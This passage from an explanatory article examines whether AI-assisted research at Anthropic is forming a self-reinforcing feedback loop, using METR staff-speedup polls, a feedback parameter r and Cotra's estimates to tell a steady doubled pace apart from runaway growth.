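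METR's report contains newer polls, in which Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 12x by October, three times what they had reported in spring. At the threshold of 15% per point, the speedup would triple over about seven points. If Anthropic's best internal model were only five points above Mythos Preview, the polls would imply feedback above the threshold. If it were 15 points above, they would imply less than 8% per point, about half of what is needed. Faster progress on the index therefore implies weaker feedback, unless productivity rises just as fast. However, METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

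The model also allows for a loop that is strong in only one area. AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score the results, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. If one part of AI research lags, it limits overall progress, much as Amdahl's law describes for a program's running time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while the easy part improves and then slows again.

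### A faster pace without runaway growth

A doubled pace doesn't require r to reach 1. While a laboratory keeps adding people and chips, its algorithms improve even without help from AI. Feedback then multiplies this pace:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, algorithms improve twice as fast, and the pace then stays there. Cotra's calculation requires them to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which means r has to be between 0.6 and 0.67. That is only slightly above the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, so METR's doubling is compatible with a loop that isn't self-sustaining.

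A doubled pace of research is equally compatible with runaway growth, because a laboratory on the way there also passes through a period when its pace has doubled. The formula applies only once the pace has settled. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This extrapolation assumes that each new model will speed up research by more than the last one did.

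The next measurements could help tell these possibilities apart. If r stays near 0.6 and Anthropic keeps adding people and chips at the old rate, its pace should level off at roughly double the old one. If the pace rises to three and then four times the old one without faster growth in staff or chips, r is increasing or has already passed 1.
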